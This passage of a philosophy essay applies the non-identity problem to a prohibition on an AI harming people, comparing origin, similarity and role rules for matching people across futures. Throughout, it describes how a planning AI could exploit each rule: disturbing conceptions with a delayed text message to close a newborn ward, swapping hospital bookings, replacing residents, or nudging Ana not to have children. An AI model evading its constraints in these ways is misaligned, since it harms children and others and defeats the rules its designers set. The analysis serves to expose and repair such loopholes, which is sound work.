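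Her migraine example is persuasive, but it needs only a small change to her genes, which a rule that tracks cells through mutations can allow. The inheritance example needs a different sperm or a swapped chromosome. Even there, the newspaper may be holding fixed Lady Glenconner's place in the family more than the woman herself. Kripke concedes in another footnote that ordinary speech seems to contain counterexamples and that they are hard to analyse, but he is convinced they are not genuine.

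Janssen-Lauret's own view, modal relativity, is that what could have been different about a person depends on which of her features are most salient in a given inquiry. If this is correct, we can't answer whether Ana has the same child in both futures until we specify the purpose of the question. The designer of a prohibition would have to specify that purpose, since the biological facts don't determine it.

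### The verdict on Ana, Bea and Cleo

Under the origin rule, M contains no pair for any of the three children. The utility of Ana's first child under the act (50) is never subtracted from that of her first child in the baseline future (80), because they are different people. The result would be the same if the 50 were a 5, or a figure for a life of constant pain. The prohibition doesn't block the act unless the designer has given unmatched people a default utility.

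The mothers do have matches. If caring for a sick child would lower Ana's welfare by more than 10, the prohibition blocks the act. This gives the children some indirect protection, but only when their suffering makes someone already alive much worse off.

### The harmless delay

A capable agent could exploit this result. Suppose an AI runs a city's services, including its hospital. In March it calculates that closing the newborn intensive care ward in December would save money. Ana will conceive in April, and her baby will need the ward in January. The child's welfare would be 80 with the ward and 50 without it.

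If the AI simply closes the ward in December and does nothing unusual before then, Ana conceives the same child in both futures. The loss is 30, and the prohibition blocks the closure. But the AI can add a step:

1. In March it moves a routine text message to all households from nine in the evening to ten. This hurts nobody, so the prohibition allows it.
2. The message slightly alters people's evenings, and the changes carry over into the following weeks. In April a different sperm fertilises Ana's egg.
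3. In December the AI closes the ward.
4. In January Ana's baby goes without intensive care and has a welfare of 50.

In the baseline future, the AI does nothing from March on and Ana has a different child, whose welfare is 80. M doesn't pair the two children, so no loss counts under the prohibition. The text message therefore turns a forbidden plan into a permitted one, and sending it takes almost no effort. A planner that looks for the permitted plan requiring the least effort could find this one in an ordinary search, without any wish to evade the rule.

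The exploit would fail with a stepwise baseline, under which the AI would compare closing the ward in December with keeping it open. By then the message would have gone out and Ana would already be pregnant, so the same child would be in both branches and the prohibition would block the closure. To avoid this, the AI would have to combine the disturbance and the damage in one step. It could, for instance, sign an irrevocable contract in March to close the ward and announce it to every household that evening. Different children would then be conceived depending on whether it signed. Many large policies, such as Parfit's Risky Policy, have this effect without anybody intending it.

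One repair is to compare each plan with every available alternative that leads to the same conceptions. If the AI sent the message but kept the ward open, Ana's delayed child would still be conceived and would be much better off, so the closure counts as a loss to that child. The repair works whenever the AI can cause the delay without the damage. It doesn't help with the announced contract, because no alternative without the contract leads to the same children.

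### Whom the rule protects

If Ana is already pregnant in March, no text message can change which sperm fertilised the egg. Her child is in both futures and the loss of 30 exceeds the threshold, so the prohibition blocks the closure. The rule protects everyone already alive in the same way. For people and pregnancies that exist at the moment of choice, it normally gives the same matches as the world model's identifiers.

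Frozen embryos get the same protection, and delaying their transfer doesn't remove it. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* points out that clinics can freeze embryos, indefinitely as far as anyone knows, and implant them at a very different time and place. Suppose a clinic would transfer an embryo this year in the baseline future, and the AI's act postpones the transfer by ten years. The rule still pairs the two people, although one is ten years younger than the other. The child therefore keeps the protection, which a child conceived in the usual way can lose through an hour's delay.

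A delay is more likely to change which child results when eggs and sperm are frozen separately than when an embryo is frozen. A stored sample contains many sperm, and a technician who works an hour later may well pick up a different one. The rule matches the resulting children only if the same sperm fertilizes the same egg in both futures. A clinic could arrange this by setting aside a particular sperm for a particular egg.

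Protection for an embryo also covers only how well the resulting person's life goes. If the AI has the clinic discard the embryo, the person it would have become lives only in the baseline future and has no match. A prohibition that ignores unmatched people would therefore forbid the AI from slightly damaging the embryo before transfer but allow it to have the embryo destroyed. To prevent this, a designer has to decide when a life begins and count its ending as a loss.

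### Could a world model predict the sperm?

MacAskill and Mogensen's figure of 200 million sperm allows a rough estimate of how often a delayed conception would still produce the same child. If the egg and the available sperm are the same after the delay, and each sperm is equally likely to fertilise the egg, the chance that the same sperm fertilises it in both futures is 1 in 200 million. The chance of at least one match among Ana, Bea and Cleo is about 3 in 200 million. An act that delayed 100 million conceptions would produce an average of 0.5 matches.

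Sperm are not equally likely to succeed, because some swim better than others. If sperm *i* has probability pᵢ of fertilising the egg, and the outcomes in the two futures are independent, the chance of a match is Σ pᵢ². This is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. But even if only one sperm in a thousand could succeed, leaving 200,000 equally likely candidates, the chance of a match would be only 1 in 200,000. It would be lower still if the later ejaculation contained some different sperm.

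Probably no world model could predict which sperm will fertilise Ana's egg. It would need to know the position and movement of each cell and, on MacAskill and Mogensen's view, the timing to within a few milliseconds. To apply the origin rule, however, the AI only needs to know whether the sperm is the same in both futures. If the act disturbs the conception, the AI can always answer "no" and, on these estimates, be wrong at most once in 200,000 cases.

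The difficult cases are those in which the act might disturb the conception. Let π be the probability that it does. If the AI multiplies each loss by the probability that the child has a match, closing the ward counts as an expected loss to Ana's child of about (1 − π) × 30. With a threshold of 10, the prohibition blocks the closure only while π is below two-thirds. An AI that can raise π above two-thirds can therefore lift the prohibition, even if it knows nothing about individual sperm.

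For conceptions further in the future, the rule has a problem that better prediction would not solve. Sperm take a couple of months to form, so the sperm for next year's conceptions do not exist at the moment of choice. To match children by sperm, the AI first needs a rule for matching sperm across the two futures. It could match sperm by the cells that produced them, but those cells may also have formed after the futures diverged. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* notes that appealing to causal origins leads to this kind of regress. Eggs are easier to match because Ana already carries the cells that her eggs will come from. In practice, a designer would probably treat all sperm that form after a disturbance as different, which leaves still more children unmatched.

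### Whether essence can carry the moral weight

In the ward example, whether the AI may close the ward depends on which sperm reached the egg. It may not close the ward if Ana is pregnant in March, but it may if she conceives in April, after the text message. Her child has a welfare of 50 in both cases, and in both the AI could have kept the ward open. Neither Ana nor her child could find out that a different sperm would otherwise have fertilised the egg.

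Dasgupta (2018), in *Essentialism and the Nonidentity Problem*, asks whether facts about essence, meaning facts about what a thing could not have lacked, can matter morally in the way the non-identity problem requires. One can doubt this whether or not essence depends on the purpose of an inquiry. If it does, as Janssen-Lauret's view implies, an inquiry into hospital care might treat "Ana's baby" as the same person whichever sperm is involved, and the excuse for closing the ward would disappear with a change of description. If essence is instead independent of anyone's purposes, it would make no difference to the baby's pain or to anything Ana hopes for, and it is unclear why permission to close a ward should depend on it.

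The best reply for the origin rule is that facts about who is who already matter morally among the living. A court that jails the wrong identical twin wrongs him, however alike the twins are, and paying one twin does not settle a debt to the other. For a delay of a month or more, the reply needs only Parfit's claim that this child would in fact never have existed, which is weaker than a theory of essence. If the AI had done nothing from March on, a different child would have been born, so Ana's delayed child would not have had a better life.

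This reply convincingly explains who has lost something relative to the baseline future, but it is a much less convincing reason to let the AI close the ward. The delayed child could have had intensive care too, and a complaint about not getting it doesn't require comparison with a future in which someone else was born. A designer who keeps the origin rule because it is accurate about identity will need a different rule to stop the AI from closing the ward.

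## Matching by similarity: Meacham's one-to-one pairing of populations

Under the origin rule, Ana's delayed child has no match in the baseline future, so the AI can let the child suffer without breaking the prohibition. A similarity rule can match the child with one in the baseline future, because the two children only have to resemble each other.

### Lewis's counterparts

The philosopher David Lewis developed counterpart theory, on which each of us exists in only one possible world. In *Counterparts of Persons and Their Bodies*, Lewis (1971) counts something in another world as your counterpart if it resembles you closely enough in important respects, and more closely than anything else in that world does. Lewis might have been a Republican because in some world he has a counterpart who is one, but he could not have been a cockatrice (a mythical beast) because no cockatrice resembles him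 closely enough.

Lewis believed that a person and his body are the same thing, but also that he could have switched bodies. To hold both views, he allowed several counterpart relations. One gives most weight to personal traits and another to bodily traits, so in a world where the switch happened he has a personal counterpart and a separate bodily counterpart. He said he didn't know how many such relations there are, and he called them all vague because they depend on how much weight each kind of similarity gets. An engineer who wants to compute M this way has to supply the features and the weights.

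*Beyond the Humphrey Objection* (Sider 2006) answers Kripke's complaint that Hubert Humphrey doesn't care whether someone like him wins an election in another world. If counterpart theory is right, the fact that Humphrey might have won is the fact that he has a counterpart who wins, and people can care about a fact under one description but not under another. Sider adds that counterpart theory doesn't require Lewis's belief that other worlds are as real as ours. A possible person could be a set of sentences describing someone, which is roughly what a child in an AI's world model is. But Sider is defending a theory of what "might have" means, which doesn't settle whether an AI should measure a child's losses against the life of another child who resembles her.

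### Wolf on vague identity

Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that the non-identity problem arises because philosophers apply too narrow a notion of identity. If gene therapy changed the DNA in every cell of a man's body, he would still own his house and owe the hospital its fee. Wolf also considers a case in which your parents had a child on the day you were born who looked and acted exactly like you, but whose genes differed in ways that only a test could detect. Wolf sees no more reason to call this child a different person than to call you one if you had been born with a different belly button.

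On this view, identity across possible worlds is vague. The characteristics that make you who you are can vary by degrees, and your identity fades as they change. Under the strictest notion of identity, you would be a different person if you had stubbed your toe on the way home. Under a very loose one, "John and Mitzi's fourth child" is the same child whatever he or she is like, which may be all an executor needs to carry out a will. Wolf thinks the right notion depends on the purpose. He accepts that Parfit's two medical programmes are equally worthwhile, and concludes that moral purposes require a notion loose enough to count the children who might be born as the same child. Ana then has the same child in both futures, so the delay does not excuse closing the ward.

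The gene therapy example is weaker than it looks, because the patient's body and history continue through the treatment, while two children from separate conceptions share neither a body nor a history. Wolf also chooses the notion of identity that gives the moral verdict he already accepts, so that notion offers little help where people dispute the verdict. He describes future victims as the class of people whose interests our choices will influence, but this doesn't tell an AI which of three baseline children to compare with which of three others. In a note, Wolf also grants that choices affecting how many people will exist raise a further problem, which he leaves for another occasion.

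### Meacham's four conditions

Meacham (2012), in *Person-affecting views and saturating counterpart relations*, proposes a pairing that works for populations of any finite size. He assumes counterpart theory but wants a counterpart relation that doesn't change with the conversation. Lewis had allowed that philosophers who say origins are essential are right in the context in which they say it, but Meacham doesn't want the moral permissibility of a girl having a child to depend on who is talking.

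Let t be the time of the choice. For each ordered pair of outcomes that the agent could bring about, a *saturating counterpart relation* maps people in the first outcome to people in the second under four conditions:

1. **One-to-one function:** nobody has two counterparts in the second outcome, and no two people share one.
2. **Before-t match:** anyone who exists before t maps to someone who also exists before t and is exactly like her up to t.
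3. **Saturation:** as many people as possible have a counterpart.
4. **Minimization:** no other mapping that meets the first three conditions would give the first outcome a lower harm.

The second condition works roughly like the identifiers that the world model gives to living people. The third guarantees that Ana's delayed child gets a match whenever there are enough children to match. Neither the third nor the fourth refers to resemblance, so the proposal doesn't pair future children by what they are like, even though it grew out of counterpart theory.

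The fourth condition relies on Meacham's measure of harm. A person's *peak* is the highest welfare that she, or her counterpart, has in any available outcome. If she has no counterpart in an outcome, her welfare there counts as 0, the level at which a life stops being worth living. The harm of an outcome W is

H(W) = Σ (peak of s − welfare of s in W)

where the sum runs over everyone s who exists in W. An option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm. Meacham assumes for simplicity that the agent knows exactly what each option would lead to.

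In Meacham's example in the first row below, a 14-year-old girl chooses between having a child now and waiting, and her own welfare is the same either way.

| First option | Second option | Harm of first | Harm of second | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child at 5 now | A child at 10 later | 5 | 0 | second only |
| One person at 10 | Two people, at 10 and 5 | 0 | 0 | both |
| Nobody | Two people, at 5 and −5 | 0 | 5 | first only |
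| Ten people at 100 | A huge number of people at 1 | 0 | 990 | first only |

Saturation pairs the girl's two possible children, so having the child now does 5 units of harm. In the second row, minimization pairs the two people at 10. The person at 5 has no counterpart, so her peak is 5 and she loses nothing. In the third row, creating a miserable person is a harm. Failing to create a happy one is not, because the sum leaves out anyone who doesn't exist in the outcome. The last row concerns Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Ten of the people at 1 have counterparts at 100, and each falls short by 99.

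However, the measure doesn't prohibit harming any particular person. If the same people exist in every outcome, their peaks are fixed, so the option with the least total harm is the one with the greatest total welfare. An AI that followed this measure could blind one woman if enough other people gained. A designer who wants to protect individuals could keep the saturating relation as M and apply the usual threshold to each person's loss.

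Another reason not to adopt Meacham's whole account is that an AI could exploit the way its verdicts depend on the available options. Suppose an agent can create nobody or create one person with a welfare of 5. Both options are permissible. If the agent can also create her with a welfare of 10, then creating her at 5 does 5 units of harm and becomes impermissible. Meacham accepts this, and argues that no theory can match our intuitions in a well-known puzzle about adding people unless its verdicts depend on the available options in this way. But if creating her at 5 is easier, the AI can first discard whatever it needs to create her at 10, and the account will then count creating her at 5 as harmless.

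The same feature can favour a future without births. Meacham considers a choice between creating nobody, creating two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, and creating two people at 6 and 9. Creating two people does 1 unit of harm either way, because one of them would have been better off under the other option, so only creating nobody is permissible. He suspects that we find this odd only because we carry over our verdicts from choices between two options. He may be right about this small example, but an AI that compares thousands of possible populations would run into the problem constantly. A prohibition that compares each act with one fixed baseline avoids this problem.

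### Pairing people by their welfare

The children of Ana, Bea and Cleo have welfare of 80, 60 and 40 respectively in the baseline, and 50, 60 and 70 if the AI acts. The first three conditions allow any complete pairing. Minimization then pairs 80 with 70, 60 with 60, and 40 with 50. The only loss is 10, which does not exceed the threshold, so the prohibition does not rule out the act.

A larger example shows how a serious loss can disappear. Suppose that 101 children will be born in the baseline future, with welfare of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. If the AI acts, 101 different children will be born with the same levels of welfare, except that a second 0 replaces the 80. One pairing matches the child at 80 with a child at 0 and all the others with children at their own level, which gives a single loss of 80. Another pairs 80 with 79, 79 with 78, and so on down to 1 with 0, which gives eighty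 losses of 1.

Both pairings have a total harm of 80, which is the minimum, so both meet all four conditions. Meacham says it doesn't matter which saturating relation one uses, because they all give the same prescriptions. That is true for his measure, which adds up the losses, but not for a threshold of 10 on each person's loss, which blocks the act under the first pairing and permits it under the second.

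If the AI may use whichever pairing suits it best, we can test an act by ranking both populations from worst off to best off. The prohibition permits the act if and only if nobody is more than δ below the baseline person of the same rank. This is no longer a rule about persons, because applying it requires only the distribution of welfare. An act that gave Ana's child a welfare of 40 and Cleo's child 80 would pass even with δ at 0. Some people may find this acceptable for strangers who are not yet conceived, and it is similar to Parfit's proposal about those who live. But the designer has given up the individual protection that was the reason for the prohibition.

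A further loophole arises when the two futures contain different numbers of people. Suppose an act would give the three children 60, 40 and 20 instead of 80, 60 and 40. Every complete pairing contains a loss of at least 20, so the prohibition blocks the act. If the AI also prevents the birth of the child at 20, minimization pairs the remaining two with the baseline children at 60 and 40. Nobody loses anything under that pairing, so preventing the birth makes the forbidden act permissible.

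### The assignment problem

Meacham allows that extra matching conditions, applied before the fourth, could identify people more plausibly. An obvious one is similarity. The AI would choose the complete pairing with the smallest total dissimilarity between paired people. This is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest cost.

Suppose the AI compares the children on features such as temperament and appearance, and gets these dissimilarities. The numbers in brackets are the children's welfare.

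| Baseline child | Ana's child if the AI acts (50) | Bea's child if the AI acts (60) | Cleo's child if the AI acts (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's (80) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bea's (60) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cleo's (40) | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Giving each baseline child her closest match would not produce a one-to-one pairing, because Ana's new child is the closest match for both Ana's and Cleo's baseline children. Closest matches also aren't always mutual. Cleo's new child most resembles Ana's baseline child, who most resembles Ana's new child.

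Three children allow six complete pairings, with totals of 5, 5, 9, 9, 10 and 10. The two cheapest are:

- **Each mother's children together:** 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Ana's child falls from 80 to 50, a loss of 30, and the prohibition blocks the act.
- **Ana's and Cleo's children crossed:** 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Ana's baseline child at 80 matches Cleo's new child at 70, and Cleo's baseline child at 40 matches Ana's new child at 50. The largest loss is 10, and the prohibition permits the act.

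If we minimize harm only to break ties in likeness, as Meacham's suggestion implies, we choose the crossed pairing, whose total harm is 10 rather than 30. We would then always resolve ties in the way that attributes the least harm to the AI.

A trivial feature can also break the tie. Suppose each difference in handedness between matched children adds 0.1 to a pairing's total, and everyone is right-handed except Ana's baseline child and Cleo's new child. The crossed pairing still totals 5, but the other pairing now matches a left-handed child with a right-handed one twice and totals 5.2. The crossed pairing is therefore used, and the prohibition permits the act. If Ana's new child is left-handed instead of Cleo's, the totals are reversed and the prohibition blocks the act, even though every child's welfare is the same as before.

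Twenty children in each future can be paired one-to-one in over two quintillion ways. Standard algorithms quickly find the pairing with the greatest total similarity, but the second-best pairing may score only slightly lower and lead to the opposite verdict.

### How an AI could steer the match

An AI that chooses the features after seeing the predictions can include handedness when this helps and leave it out when it doesn't. Even features that look reasonable can hide losses. Eyesight, for example, seems relevant to what a child is like, but if it counts, a child who goes blind because of the act will tend to match a baseline child who would have been blind anyway. Any feature that tracks welfare has this effect to some degree, and many do, including health, schooling and length of life. At the extreme, the AI pairs people by welfare alone.

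The AI can also change the features that the matching compares. Suppose a difference in place of birth adds 0.1 to the dissimilarities in the table. In the baseline future, Ana gives birth at the North hospital and Cleo at the South. If the AI's plan keeps these bookings, the total dissimilarity is 5 when each mother's children are paired with each other and 5.2 when they are paired across mothers, so the prohibition blocks the act. If the AI swaps the bookings, the totals become 5.2 and 5, and the prohibition permits the act.

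If the hospitals are equally good, the swap hurts nobody. It works like the text message that lets an AI evade the origin rule by disturbing a conception, except that the message leaves Ana's child without a match, while the swap gives her baseline child a more convenient one. A planner searching for permitted acts could find either act without intending to cheat.

### Morphing one person into another

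Lewis pointed out that similarity isn't transitive, because little differences add up to big ones. Chappell gives an example in *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011). One world contains a boy called Jack, and another contains a better-off girl called Jill. A third contains Janus, a mixture of the two whose welfare lies between theirs. Janus resembles Jack and Jill closely enough to be a counterpart of both, but they are too different to be each other's counterparts.

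The philosopher Caspar Hare (2009), in *The ethics of morphing*, uses chains of this kind to argue that we may weigh one person's gains against another's losses, just as we weigh gains and losses within a single life. A morphing sequence is a series of possible states of affairs across which one person gradually turns into another. Chappell sets out the argument in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011):

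1. Each world in the sequence contains a baby, and the next world contains a counterpart of that baby who is slightly better off.
2. A minimally decent person prefers each world to the one before it, since somebody is better off and nobody is worse off.
3. Rational preferences are transitive.
4. So she must prefer the last world, with Jill, to the first, with Jack, although no particular person is better off in it.

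The conclusion also applies to cases other than births. According to Elizabeth Harman's 2015 review of *The Limits of Kindness*, the book in which Hare develops the argument, it implies that you should kill Amy to save Brian and Celia. Each step towards that outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but Amy's death would count under a prohibition that compares the first and last worlds directly.

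Chappell objects that a parent who loves Jack can stop partway, at the last world in which Jack still has a counterpart. Hare replied in the comments on Chappell's post that a parent who knew only that one of two neighbouring worlds was actual would surely hope for the one in which her child, whoever that was, had the better life. Chappell found this persuasive for each pair of neighbours but doubted that such preferences must be transitive across the whole sequence. *Option dependent preferences* (2011) identifies another gap in Hare's argument. Usually the agent can bring about only the first or the last world, so Hare needs a further principle to apply these preferences when the worlds in between are unavailable. Anyone who accepts Meacham's account has reason to doubt such a principle, because the account's verdicts depend on which options are available.

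For a planning AI, however, the intermediate worlds can be real drafts of a plan. Suppose the first draft leads to the births of Jack, with welfare 80, and Jill, with welfare 40. The AI revises the plan many times, and each revision makes both children slightly better off and changes them a little. Eventually the better-off child is just like Jill and the worse-off child is just like Jack. They have to change in different respects at different times, or they would become indistinguishable halfway. In the final draft, the child like Jill has welfare 81 and the child like Jack has welfare 41.

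Every revision passes if the AI checks each draft only against the previous one, but if it checks the final draft against the first, Jack has lost 39 and the prohibition blocks the plan. The AI should therefore compare every draft with the same baseline. The stepwise baseline won't work for this because it moves forward with each action. It defeats the text message under the origin rule, but under a similarity rule an AI could carry out the morphing sequence as a series of real actions before either child was conceived.

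Hare also holds that what you rationally prefer depends only on the qualitative features of the outcomes. Chappell's counterexample is a universe with two mirror-image halves, in which one of two exactly similar children will be tortured. A parent may care a great deal whether the victim is her own child or the duplicate. Matching people only by their features would not distinguish the two children. This is a good reason to match living children by the world model's identifiers and use similarity only for people conceived after the choice.

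### Fixed features and admissible pairings

A defender of similarity can have the designer fix the features and their weights before the AI makes any predictions. Williams (2013), for example, suggests that biological, environmental and decisional similarity are three objective kinds that are relevant in cases before birth. A fixed list stops the AI from choosing features to suit an act, but the AI could still swap the hospital bookings, since place of birth could be on the list from the start.

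Another safeguard is to consider more than one pairing. When several people are exactly alike, Meacham suggests that one could use any or all of the precise relations that fit. A cautious designer could extend this to near-ties and block an act if a loss exceeds the threshold under any admissible pairing. Suppose a pairing is admissible if its total is within 0.5 of the lowest. The two pairings with the lowest totals in the example are then both admissible, so the loss of 30 blocks the act whether or not the AI swaps the bookings.

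This makes steering harder but still possible. If an AI started from the tie at 5 and arranged three features of weight 0.1 as it arranged the hospitals, it would raise the unwelcome pairing to 5.6, outside the margin. A wider margin would require more manipulation, which auditors might notice more easily, but it would also produce more false harms. If all six pairings were admissible, the AI could act only if the worst-off new child was no more than δ below the best-off baseline child. Even an act that replaced the three children with others at exactly 80, 60 and 40 would fail, because one of the pairings matches 80 with 40.

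The designer could instead exclude every feature the AI can influence. This removes place of birth, health and schooling, as well as temperament and appearance, because changing the time of conception changes the child's genes. The remaining features are mostly facts about the parents that were settled before the choice, such as who the mother is and how many children she already has. Matching on those features alone pairs Ana's baseline child with her new child because both are her first, so the similarity rule has become a role rule.

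## Matching by role: Hare's "whoever will be her child"

A role rule pairs Ana's baseline child with her delayed child because each is her first, whether or not they resemble each other.

The best-known defence of this kind of comparison is Hare's role-affecting approach in *Voices from another world* (2007). On this view, it can matter morally that an act is worse *de dicto* for Ana's first child, whoever that turns out to be, even if it is worse for no particular child. Parfit thought this irrelevant, and compared it to the "skill" of a general who is always on the winning side because he changes sides when he is about to lose.

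### The safety officer

Hare agrees with Parfit about many cases, which Harrington (2022) goes through in *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem*. In a joke that goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, Zsa Zsa says she keeps her husband young and healthy by getting a new one every five years. Someone who befriends a cancer patient makes "my newest friend" less healthy, but doesn't make the patient sicker. And if you turn round in your office so that a sicker colleague is the nearest person on your right, nobody should care.

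Tess, a state safety officer, is a harder case for Parfit. She makes seat belts compulsory, and a year later car accident injuries are less severe. But fastening a belt takes a few seconds, and accidents depend on split-second timing, so the rule also changes who has them. Most of that year's victims would have had no accident without the rule. The rule was worse for them *de re*, and so is any other rule she might introduce. Yet Tess has clearly done her job, which was to make whoever has an accident healthier than whoever would otherwise have had one.

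According to Harrington, an obligation of this kind matters morally on two conditions. The agent must have a special responsibility for the people who fit the description, and there must be no way to express that responsibility *de re*. Both conditions seem to hold for a woman who can either conceive a child with serious health problems now or take medicine for two months and then conceive a healthy one. A parent has a special responsibility for her child's health, and this woman can't fulfill it by making a particular child healthier, because her choice determines which child she has.

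Some AI systems meet the first condition more easily than others. An AI that runs a hospital has a responsibility much like Tess's for the babies born there. It is less clear that an AI that sets electricity prices has any special responsibility for Ana's first child, although its prices may affect who that child is. A designer can settle this by writing the prohibition to cover such children, but their protection then comes from the designer's decision rather than from the analogy with Tess.

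### What Tess's case supports

The philosopher Valentina Urbanek, whose objection Harrington discusses, thinks that Tess's obligation is to drivers. The seat-belt rule lowers each driver's risk of dying in a crash, which makes particular, existing people better off, so we can praise Tess without appealing to *de dicto* betterness. This is a good explanation of why Tess did well, and it weakens the analogy with the mother, whose choice doesn't lower a risk for any child who would exist whatever she chose. Harrington replies that a plausible *de re* reading doesn't show the *de dicto* one to be irrelevant. That is right, but the analogy was supposed to be a positive reason to accept the *de dicto* reading, and it is now a weaker one.

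David Boonin's objection concerns what Tess should improve. Her job could be to make accident victims as healthy as possible, or to reduce the harm that accidents do to them. Suppose a crash would injure a frail man and lower his welfare from 50 to 30. An AI redirects the crash towards a healthy woman, whose welfare falls from 90 to 50. "The accident victim" is now 20 better off, even though the crash does twice as much damage. Boonin concludes that only the duty to reduce harm is plausible in Tess's case. But the mother's child has no earlier state from which to measure the harm, so only the duty to maximise health condemns her choice. (He also imagines a new doctor who could make "my patients" healthier by accepting only healthy people.)

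The formula u₀(p) − uₐ(q) compares levels of welfare, so Boonin's objection applies to an AI that matches crash victims by role. But both people in the crash are alive when the AI chooses, and matching them by identifier would show that the woman has lost 40. This suggests matching by role only for people who don't yet exist. They have no earlier level of welfare, so the AI can only compare levels.

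### Counting a child who never exists

If the AI acts, Ana's baseline child never exists, yet the role rule still measures her delayed child's loss against the baseline child's welfare of 80. Anyone who thinks only actual people matter will object to this comparison. Hare calls their view moral actualism and argues that it makes an act's moral status depend on whether the agent performs it.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to bring about the birth of a child whose life would be nothing but pain. If it does, the child is an actual person and the act is wrong. If it doesn't, the child never exists, so no actual person would have been the victim and the act would have been permissible. The AI needs to know whether the act is permissible before it decides, but the answer depends on what it decides.

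*Modal Ethics* (2018) describes another version, on which the people who count in assessing an act are those who would exist if the agent performed it. A planner can apply this version before acting, but it gives the wrong kind of answer for Ana. It implies that closing the ward wrongs nobody, because the child who exists if the AI acts has a life worth living at 50 and no better alternative. *Modal Ethics* rejects both versions, using a case in which agents who create new people could have made them better off without unduly burdening anyone else.

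Weinberg (2012), in *Existence*, holds that only people who do, did or will exist matter morally. She argues that the views of Hare and David Velleman, who both recommend thinking of one's children *de dicto*, run into difficulties in the common non-identity cases. In Ana's case, Weinberg's position means that the AI owes nothing to the child at 80 if that child will never be born.

One reply is that the complaint belongs to the child who is actually born, whom Weinberg does count, and that the baseline child's welfare serves only as a measure of what Ana's first child would have had. This fits Hare's summary of his paper, where he says that what would have happened to the person in your position sometimes matters, even if that person never exists. Similarly, a trustee who holds money for "the eldest grandchild" owes the whole sum to whichever grandchild turns out to be the eldest, even if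 his own conduct affected who was born. But the trustee owes that money because somebody set it aside, and nobody has set aside a welfare of 80 for Ana's first child. The analogy therefore doesn't settle whether she is entitled to the baseline level, which is what Weinberg and Hare disagree about.

Hare could also point out that which child will exist isn't settled before the AI chooses. Either child might be born, so the AI has to consider both. This is a good reason for the AI to predict both lives, but it doesn't yet show that the AI should subtract one child's welfare from the other's.

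### Offices and expected persons

We can avoid comparing two people by treating an act as damage to an office. If an outgoing mayor burns the city's records, whoever wins the next election takes over a damaged office. Closing the newborn ward similarly takes something away from whoever is born in the city next January. A designer could then require the AI to preserve what comes with a position, such as access to intensive care, without predicting who will occupy it. One advantage is that the AI couldn't satisfy this requirement by finding a healthier occupant. However, the rule no longer measures whether anyone's life goes worse, since a child may do well in a city without a ward or badly in a city with one.

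Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, also defends the rights of future people without matching them. On this account, people who are sufficiently likely to exist are "expected persons" and already have rights against us. If we spend money on trivial benefits for ourselves instead of preventing the worst effects of climate change, we wrong people who will live two thousand years from now, even if a later generation solves the problem before they are born.

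Floris follows the philosopher Rahul Kumar in holding that a future person's particular identity is irrelevant to what we owe her. It is enough that she is an instance of a morally valuable type. Floris doesn't claim to solve the non-identity problem. On this view, we wrong a future person by ignoring her claims at the time of the choice, not by leaving her below a baseline. This gives us a reason to care about future people whoever they turn out to be. Although the view resembles a role view, it doesn't supply a matching rule M, because billions of people may fit the description "expected person" at once, and the description doesn't tell an AI which of them to compare with which.

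### The verdict on Ana, Bea and Cleo

The role rule pairs each woman's first child in the baseline future with her first child in the future where the AI acts. Under this rule, Ana's first child loses 30, so the prohibition blocks the act.

With matching by role, delaying the conceptions no longer helps the AI, because whichever child Ana has is still her first. The announced contract to close the ward doesn't help it either, for the same reason. For births in the next year or two, matching by role is a large improvement on the origin rule.

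Matching by role also creates false harms. If an act delays many conceptions and changes nothing else, the new children will have different genes, and about half will be worse off than the children they replace. An AI with perfect predictions would have to treat some of these differences as harm. An AI that cannot predict anyone's genes would expect each new child to be as well off as the child they replace, so it would avoid this error.

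Roles defined by birth also become less useful the further ahead the AI predicts. The victims of Parfit's Risky Policy live two centuries from now, or about eight generations. To match one of them, the AI might need to find Ana's first child's first child, and so on, in both futures. If four in five births at each step have a counterpart in the other future, only about one in six of these lines of descent would have a match after eight generations (0.8⁸). A designer who wants to protect people that far ahead will be tempted to use broader roles, such as "resident of the valley".

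### Replacing the residents

Broader roles let the AI swap the people who fill them. Suppose five residents of a town each have a welfare of 40. The AI moves them elsewhere, where they fall to 30, and replaces them with five newcomers at 60, who would have had the same welfare if they hadn't moved. The original residents each lose 10 and the newcomers gain nothing, but if M pairs people by the role "resident", each original resident is matched with a newcomer and the change is counted as a gain of 20 for each of the five.

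A threshold of 10 would permit a loss of exactly 10 even if the AI tracked each person, so δ is 5 here. A rule that uses identifiers then blocks the plan, while the role rule permits it. The plan applies Zsa Zsa's method to a town. An AI instructed to improve residents' welfare could easily arrive at it, since exchanging the residents may take fewer resources than helping them.

In Harrington's family version, a father of three could improve his children's diet or replace them with adopted children who already eat better. Urbanek concludes that if there is a *de re* way to make things better for your children, it takes priority over any *de dicto* obligation. Harrington doubts that a single case establishes a general principle. But the second condition in Hare's argument already excludes the replacement, because the father can help the particular children he has, and it excludes matching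 the five residents by role as well.

### Leaving a role empty

An AI can also avoid a loss by making sure nobody fills the role. Suppose it wants to close the ward. If Ana has a child, the prohibition blocks the closure because of the loss of 30. If the AI first leads her to have no child, perhaps by arranging her shifts so she never finds a good time, "Ana's first child" describes nobody in Fₐ. The baseline child is then unmatched, and a prohibition that ignores unmatched people permits the closure. Ana is alive, so serious disappointment at having no child would count as her own loss, but the AI could avoid that too by persuading her that she had never wanted children.

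The designer could assign a welfare of 0 to an empty role. Leading Ana to have no child would then count as a loss of 80, so the AI could not do it. But it also could not offer her a job that she would prefer to having children, or tell her where to get contraception. Ana would in effect have an obligation to fill the role, and the AI would have to enforce it.

*Challenging the Principle of Actual and Prospective Existence* suggests a principle between these two options. The imagined needs of people who will never exist count only once someone has decided to bring a person into existence. After that decision, there is a moral reason to have the best-off child one can. A designer could adapt this by protecting the role "Ana's first child" from the moment Ana decides to have a child. She would remain free to decide against having one, but an AI with the goal of closing the ward would have a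 reason to influence her before she decided.

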